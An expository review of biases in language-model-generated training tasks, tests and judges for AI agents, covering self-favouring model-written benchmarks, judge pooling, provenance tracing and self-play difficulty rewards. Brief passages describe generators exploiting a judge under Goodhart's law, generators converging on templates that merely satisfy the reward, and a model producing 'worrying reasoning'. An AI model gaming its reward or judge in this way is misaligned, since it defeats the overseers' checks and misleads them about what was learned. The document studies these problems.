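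Small effects would take many test attempts and training runs to detect. Researchers would need about 2,200 independent test attempts per robot controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the 3.2 percentage points between people's tasks and GPT-4o's in the RoboGene study. They would also need several training runs on tasks from each source to rule out luck in training.

### When the test shares the blind spot

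Human-written tests are slow to produce, so developers often let a model write the test or grade the results. But if the model that generates the training tasks also writes the test, the test can hide that model's bias. Suppose the model generates too few chores, so an agent trained on its tasks succeeds at 90% of ball games but only 20% of chores. If 95% of the model's test is ball games, the agent scores 86.5%. On a test divided equally between the two, it scores 55%.

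Removing tasks that appear in both the training and test sets doesn't expose the bias. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer, had a language model propose tasks for simulated websites in two separate phases, one for training and one for a held-out test, and made sure that no task appeared in both. This prevents the agent from passing the test by memorizing tasks, but a kind of task that the language model rarely proposes would be rare in both sets.

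Testing an agent on outside benchmarks helps detect the bias, but a benchmark that resembles the training tasks can still overstate an agent's ability. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), an agent trained on generated websites improved on three outside benchmarks, with the largest gains on the two that most resembled its training tasks.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a related effect in question-and-answer tests. The researchers had seven models write tests and had each take all the tests. They then divided each model's score on a test by the average score of all seven. This ratio was higher on the model's own test than on a human-made one, by 0.103 in math and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with an average score on the human-made math test would therefore score about 10% above average on its own.

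The choice of questions explained only part of this. In math, Yuan and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to wrong answer keys, 18% to the subjects of the questions and 15% to their wording. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and receives credit for it. An agent could benefit in the same way from a checker based on the agent's own misunderstanding of the task. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that translation tests favor the models that wrote them more when the source texts are in languages the models know poorly, where they fall back on a few repetitive patterns. By analogy, a generator's own test might be least trustworthy for the kinds of task the generator writes badly.

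Chen and colleagues' evaluation of robot tasks shows how a judge's weakness can look like a fault in the tasks. Vision-language models used eight images from each attempt to score, from 0 to 10, how completely the robot had finished the task. Chen and colleagues compared some of these scores with those of 18 robotics researchers and concluded that the framework agreed with people on the vast majority of tasks. But one model, LLaVA, gave 8 out of 10 to all ten RoboGen tasks in the comparison, while people's average scores ranged from 4.8 to 9.3.

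GPT-4's scores for RoboGen were closer to people's, averaging 6.7 against 7.4. But for GenSim's task of inserting colored objects in order, people gave a 9.5 and GPT-4 gave a 5.6. GenSim shows its scenes from above, and Chen and colleagues think the vision models had seen too few such images. GenSim therefore got low completion scores largely because the judge couldn't identify what the robot had done. A system that filtered tasks by these scores would discard good ones because of the camera angle.

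Even with a perfect judge, other parts of the evaluation could miss a gap. The researchers left out RoboGen's soft-material tasks, which weren't public, and its walking tasks, which robots learned poorly. They tested "generalization" by changing colors, objects and starting positions within the same groups of tasks, so the test would also lack any skill missing from training. And without a reference distribution, the framework couldn't detect a missing kind of task.

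This case shows that a judge can agree with people overall and still make large errors on one kind of task. It doesn't prove that the judge and the generator share preferences, because poor visual perception is enough to explain the low scores, and vision models have improved a great deal since 2024. Using a judge from another model family should expose some of these errors, since at least one judge must be wrong when the two disagree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because two families trained on much of the same web text can make the same mistakes.

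### Tracing proposals to training text

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the source of a preference. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds passages from the answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tool uses a sorted index to find the matches in about 4.5 seconds, and it shows the longest and most unusual ones.

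A researcher could use OLMo as a task generator and trace its proposals to its training data with OLMoTrace. For example, a proposed task's description of a bridge with moving segments might match a video game guide, a robotics paper or a post-training example. OLMoTrace covers all stages of training, so it can show which stage a matching passage came from. In one case, it found that a step in OLMo's solution to a competition math problem also appeared in the post-training data.

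Counting matches by training stage would be misleading because pretraining text makes up about 99% of the data and post-training text less than 0.04%. Common phrases will mostly match pretraining text even if post-training shaped the answer.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The model might have written the same sentence without seeing that document. Thousands of differently worded documents could also produce a preference for ball games without any exact match. Older methods try to identify causes more directly. *TRAK* (2023) tries to find the training examples that led a model to produce a particular output, and its tests included facts that a language model had learned from a known set of abstracts. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, a classic method of this kind, to require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

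Generated environments are harder to trace than descriptions because programmers and models rename things freely. A function for a rolling ball might be identical to one in the training data except for its variable names, and an exact search would miss most of it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can handle renamed variables. It first searches for similar code with embeddings, then compares short fragments. Gurioli and colleagues tested it on collections of up to 100,000 snippets, far fewer than a modern model learns from. They also point out that finding similar code doesn't establish that the model memorized it.

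Counts may be more useful than individual matches for detecting bias. The index behind OLMoTrace can count phrases, so a researcher could measure how often the training text mentions laundry, rope, ball games and bridges, then check whether OLMo proposes the most mentioned activities most often. A strong correlation would support reporting bias as an explanation, though these activities might also be easier to program or more popular with the people who rated answers in post-training. Separating these causes would require changing the training text.

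## Ways to change what gets proposed

A developer who finds too few chores in an agent's training can raise the chance that the generator proposes a chore (p), that the chore becomes a working environment with a checker (b), or that the judge accepts it (m). Because these probabilities multiply, raising one does little if another is close to zero, so a judge that accepts every chore has no effect if the generator never proposes any.

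### Pooling several models

The judge is the easiest part to change, because a developer can add more models. Mishra and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models would reproduce the spread of people's opinions about math problems, which single models mostly failed to do. They tried all 4,083 combinations of two or more of their 12 models. The best one combined three Mistral models with OpenAI's o3. Its ratings were 9.07 points from people's, while the best single model's were 12.4 points away. Two halves of the human group differed from each other by 9.5 points.

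Among 4,083 combinations, some will fit well by luck. The researchers therefore also chose combinations using four fifths of the problems and tested them on the rest. The distance hardly changed, at 9.13, although a different set of models came out best. The comparison with people still favors the pool a little, because the two halves are small groups and random differences increase the distance between them.

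A larger pool isn't necessarily better. Pools of more than four models tended to be further from people's ratings, and GPT-5 and o3 together were 20.6 points away, hardly closer than either was alone. These two come from the same developer and probably make similar judgments. But three of the four models in the best pool also share a developer, so the only safe way to choose a pool is to measure how it performs.

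The way the system combines the judges' answers also matters. Suppose 30% of the judges in a large pool would accept a task about bargaining. If the system asks one judge at random each time, such tasks get through 30% of the time. A majority vote of the whole pool would reject them all, and a rule that three randomly chosen judges must all accept would let through 2.7%. GenSim used a rule like the last one, with GPT-4 answering three times.

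Pooling generators would change p, whereas pooling judges changes only m, and there is some reason to expect that pooling generators would add variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, write 1,000 queries each without any examples, and the subjects differed markedly between models. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, though later training could also have caused it. A mixture of generators still won't cover subjects that all of them neglect. Mishra and colleagues' 12 models may share such gaps, because the contest problems the models wrote clustered apart from those written by people.

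The model that judges problems best may not be the best at generating them. Mistral 7B's ratings were closest to people's and o3's were furthest away, but people gave o3's problems a higher average score (62, versus 59 for Mistral 7B's).

### Human feedback on interest

Zhang and colleagues expected OMNI's judge to go wrong eventually because of Goodhart's law, and they proposed a remedy called Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. A language model's judgments of what is interesting are most likely to be reliable for the kinds of task people write about. A generator that keeps searching for tasks the judge will accept can drift away from those, and eventually it finds tasks that the judge accepts but people would call pointless. People would label some of these mistakes, and the developers would retrain the judge on the labels. They would have to repeat this process because the generator could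 find new tasks that the retrained judge wrongly accepts.

Nobody seems to have published a task generator that works this way. The closest method is for algorithms that search for a collection of good but different solutions. The designer usually decides which differences count, but this method learns this from people's judgments of how similar the solutions are. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding et al.) also describes updating the measure as the search finds new solutions. The method matched hand-designed measures on standard robotics and reinforcement learning benchmarks. In image generation, it produced more varied images, and people preferred the results.

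The method doesn't propose tasks, but a generator could use the same idea to decide whether a new task really differs from those in the archive. People would probably have merged GenSim's several tasks about colored objects and bowls into one.

In Faldor and colleagues' system, the judge evaluates only finished tasks, so a better judge can remove tasks but can't request a different kind. Suppose chores make up 5% of the working tasks and the developer wants them to make up 32% of the tasks kept. Even if the judge accepts every chore, it has to reject 89% of everything else, and the system has to build more than six working tasks for each one it keeps. Training the generator on the same human labels would waste less work because it would change which tasks get proposed.

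The wording of the question people are asked could matter more than the amount of feedback they give. People enjoyed the pastimes GPT-4o proposed even though it proposed too few chores, so asking them which tasks are interesting might not correct the shortage. They would probably answer differently if asked which tasks a household robot should practice.

Written criteria are an easier way to correct a judge. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which an answer's length, formatting or confident tone could mislead a judge. On average, each model chose correctly 36–54% of the time without criteria and 64–84% of the time with them. The models judged answers, not proposed tasks. A judge that follows a list of criteria will also still miss anything the list leaves out.

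### Feedback from the agent

A system can also train the generator on the agent's results. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both proposes tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, its input and its output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is:

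R = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The proposer earns most for tasks the solver can only just manage. R-Zero, a similar system that writes reasoning questions, gives the highest reward when s is one half. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, do the same for agents that use software tools, with this reward:

R = exp(−k(s − 0.5)²)

Here k sets how quickly the reward falls as s moves away from the target. The target is one half because an agent learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If each attempt scores 0 or 1, the variance of the scores is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.5.

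GenEnv raised a small model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. At first this agent solved 14% of the generated tasks, but for most of training it solved between 40% and 60%. A version whose generator never learned from the agent did 12.3% worse. GenEnv's agent also slightly outperformed one trained on about 3.3 times as much synthetic data, which the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. This is good evidence that feedback helps the generator set a better difficulty. Guo and colleagues did not measure which subjects became more common among the tasks.

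Rewarding the generator for proposing tasks of useful difficulty could help an agent move beyond the tasks that pretraining favors. As the agent masters ball games, the reward for proposing easy ones falls, while the reward is higher for a neglected skill with a lower success rate, such as chores. But the generator can respond by proposing harder ball games instead. And if the agent fails every chore, Absolute Zero gives no reward for proposing chores, and GenEnv leaves them out of the generator's training because their success rate is too far from one half.

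There is also a mathematical reason to expect the prior to persist. GenEnv penalizes its generator for moving far from its starting point, so the idealized formula for post-training applies here. The reward depends only on how often the agent solves a task, so if the agent solves a chore and a ball game equally often, the formula implies that training leaves the ratio between their proposal shares unchanged. Real training only approximates this formula, but the reward itself doesn't favor chores over equally difficult ball games.

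In *LEACL*, a robot-training method by Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, a language model divides a job such as opening a drawer into steps and defines the ways each step can vary. An ordinary algorithm then chooses among those variations based on the robot's results. It can move the robot from opening the drawer a quarter of the way to opening it fully, but it can't add an object, such as a sponge, that the language model didn't include.

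Generators trained this way often come to propose a narrower range of questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, report that systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early, partly because the questions they generate converge on familiar kinds. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), such generators settle on a few question templates that satisfy the reward, and standard diversity measures don't detect the narrowing.

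*R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two reasons why the repetition goes unnoticed. Systems compare questions only within the current batch, so the generator can repeat the same kinds of question in later batches. They also compare wording, so they miss differently worded questions that require the same reasoning. For example, a question about two trains and one about two taps can share few words but be solved with the same equation.

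*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied Absolute Zero with two small models. Training made the models more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The models' outputs also became less varied. Changing the proposer's target to a 50% success rate reduced accuracy by 2%, so that target isn't always best.

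A narrow set of tasks can teach broad skills. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues trained a small coding model only on tasks about programs, and its average math score rose from 23.9 to 39.1. If skills always transferred this well, it would matter much less which subjects a generator proposed. However, Absolute Zero's tasks are limited to what a program can check. The system runs each proposed program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, which rules out programs with random results.

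A developer can reward breadth directly. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Vaibhav Mishra (2026) presents Prism, which groups about 12,500 human contest problems into 128 clusters and counts how often the generator visits each one. It multiplies the difficulty reward by:

1 + 5 · exp(−visits to this cluster / average visits per cluster)

Prism gives a question from an unvisited cluster six times the basic reward, and one from a cluster with an average number of visits about 2.8 times. It beat five similar systems, including R-Zero, on six of seven math benchmarks, and led R-Zero by about four points on one of them. The bonus may not account for all of its lead, because Prism also restarts the generator from the latest solver in each round.

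Unlike a pure difficulty reward, this bonus changes the balance between subjects. But the clusters come from human contest problems, so a subject missing from those problems has no cluster or bonus of its own. A question that the solver gets right less than half the time earns nothing, however rare its subject is.

### Tasks from outside the model

Developers can also make the proposals more varied by giving the generator material it didn't write, which changes the context c and therefore p. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested this with 175 instructions from an existing collection. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. A set of ten equally common and completely different kinds would score 10.

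Without examples, the most varied model scored 12.0 for variety. The best of four ways of using the examples raised the score to 29.1. The examples themselves scored 20.0, but the comparison is uneven because 1,000 generated queries have more room for variety than 175 examples. All four methods also moved the queries closer to the examples, so the choice of examples matters. Yu, Mou and colleagues warn that repeated training could amplify any bias in the examples, though this experiment involved no training.

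Yu, Liang and colleagues did test examples during training. Their system, R-Few, gives R-Zero's generator zero to five human examples at a time, drawn from 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 web questions. Another system, SPICE, has the generator write questions about passages from a large collection of documents. The table gives average scores on nine math and general reasoning benchmarks for two model sizes.

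| Training | Human material | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 1% of the questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 5% of the questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All the questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both versions of R-Few scored higher than R-Zero, and Yu, Liang and colleagues report that training was more stable. However, R-Few's solver also trained on the human examples, so better proposals can explain at most part of the gain. Vaibhav Mishra objects that R-Few tilts the questions toward the subjects people chose. This tilt is a drawback for a system meant to explore freely, but a developer with a reference distribution wants it.

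Prompting a generator with documents can lead it to propose tasks on subjects it would otherwise rarely cover. But people wrote the documents, so a random sample of web pages reintroduces reporting bias. Cleaning guides, repair manuals and job descriptions should produce more tasks about chores than news articles would, though nobody seems to have tested this on a task generator.

Surveying people directly about ordinary activities can avoid much of this bias. BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household activities, started from a survey of what people want robots to do. Time-use surveys instead measure how people spend their time, which includes hours of eating and watching television that few people want a robot to do for them.

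A developer could put the survey's results in the prompt, but descriptions of people did little to make models' choices more human in earlier experiments. It is safer to have an ordinary program draw an activity at the surveyed rate and let the model fill in the details, much as the office simulation did with measured frequencies. This sets the proposal share of each activity directly. To get the right training share as well, the developer has to allow for later losses:

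requests(k) ∝ target share(k) / (b(k) · m(k))

In the invented log of 1,000 proposals, 45% of chores and 60% of ball games survived coding and judging. To end up with equal numbers of each, a developer would request four chores for every three ball games.

This is probably the most dependable remedy for a shortage that someone has already noticed. It can't help with kinds of tasks that the system never manages to build or that the survey left out. The model's preferences also remain within each category. A generator asked for laundry tasks might always propose folding shirts and never removing a stain.

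### Worlds that nobody has to program

When a world's rules are hard to code, a developer can instead use a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates simulated worlds of this kind from text descriptions, and the company's SIMA 2 agent has practiced in some of them.

Learned simulators could raise b for many tasks. RoboGen's robot couldn't fill a kettle because the 3D model's lid didn't come off. A simulator that had learned from video how lids behave wouldn't need a 3D model built with a removable lid. But it would still need a way to recognize success, so some tasks would remain easier to check than others.

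The video could also introduce its own bias. People film soccer matches far more often than drain repairs, so a learned simulator may be least accurate for activities that are rarely filmed. This is an inference by analogy with reporting bias in text.

The language model's biases also remain. Gemini sets SIMA 2's tasks, so even with an almost unlimited supply of worlds, an agent could still practice mostly what Gemini tends to propose. Nobody seems to have compared the mix of tasks in learned worlds with the mix in programmed ones.

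### Which tasks to aim for

All these remedies require someone to decide what the generator should propose instead. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they want agents for different purposes.

One option is to aim for tasks that people find worthwhile. Human interest is a useful filter when most learnable tasks are pointless, but people differ in what interests them. Mishra and colleagues ask whose interests a model should match, and at what level of mathematical experience. A tutor's problems should suit the student, while a system that looks for new mathematics may need to apply research mathematicians' standards.

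Developers of commercial agents have good reason to train them on the tasks customers will need, but the most useful practice doesn't always resemble those tasks. Pianists practice scales, and a household robot has to learn to get up after a fall, even though customers wouldn't request that as a task. An agent that practices only what customers request could also miss easier tasks that prepare it for harder ones.

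Zhao and colleagues argue for going beyond human tasks altogether, because if AI systems surpass people, they may learn little from tasks that people design. This is plausible for subjects like mathematics, where a program or proof checker can confirm an answer that no person would have found. However, people designed Absolute Zero's three types of task, so its results don't show that a system can find worthwhile types by itself. Tasks that nobody has thought of also have no reference distribution, so nobody could measure whether an agent was undertrained on them.

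Unfamiliar tasks are also harder for people to supervise, because a person who can't understand a task will have trouble telling whether an agent has learned the intended skill or a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues report that one of their models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and they call for safety-aware training. They don't show that the self-proposed tasks caused this reasoning.

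Part of the disagreement goes away if developers separate what an agent should be good at from what it should practice. The value of a training mix d can be written as:

V(d) = Σ w_k · S_k(d)

Here w_k is the importance of behavior k, and S_k(d) is the agent's success rate on it after training on d. For a household robot, the developer can set the weights according to expected use and then choose the mix with the highest total, even if it includes exercises that no customer would request. For an agent meant to make discoveries, nobody can list all the important behaviors in advance, so its developers have to rely on experts, a wider group of people or a language model to judge what is worth exploring.
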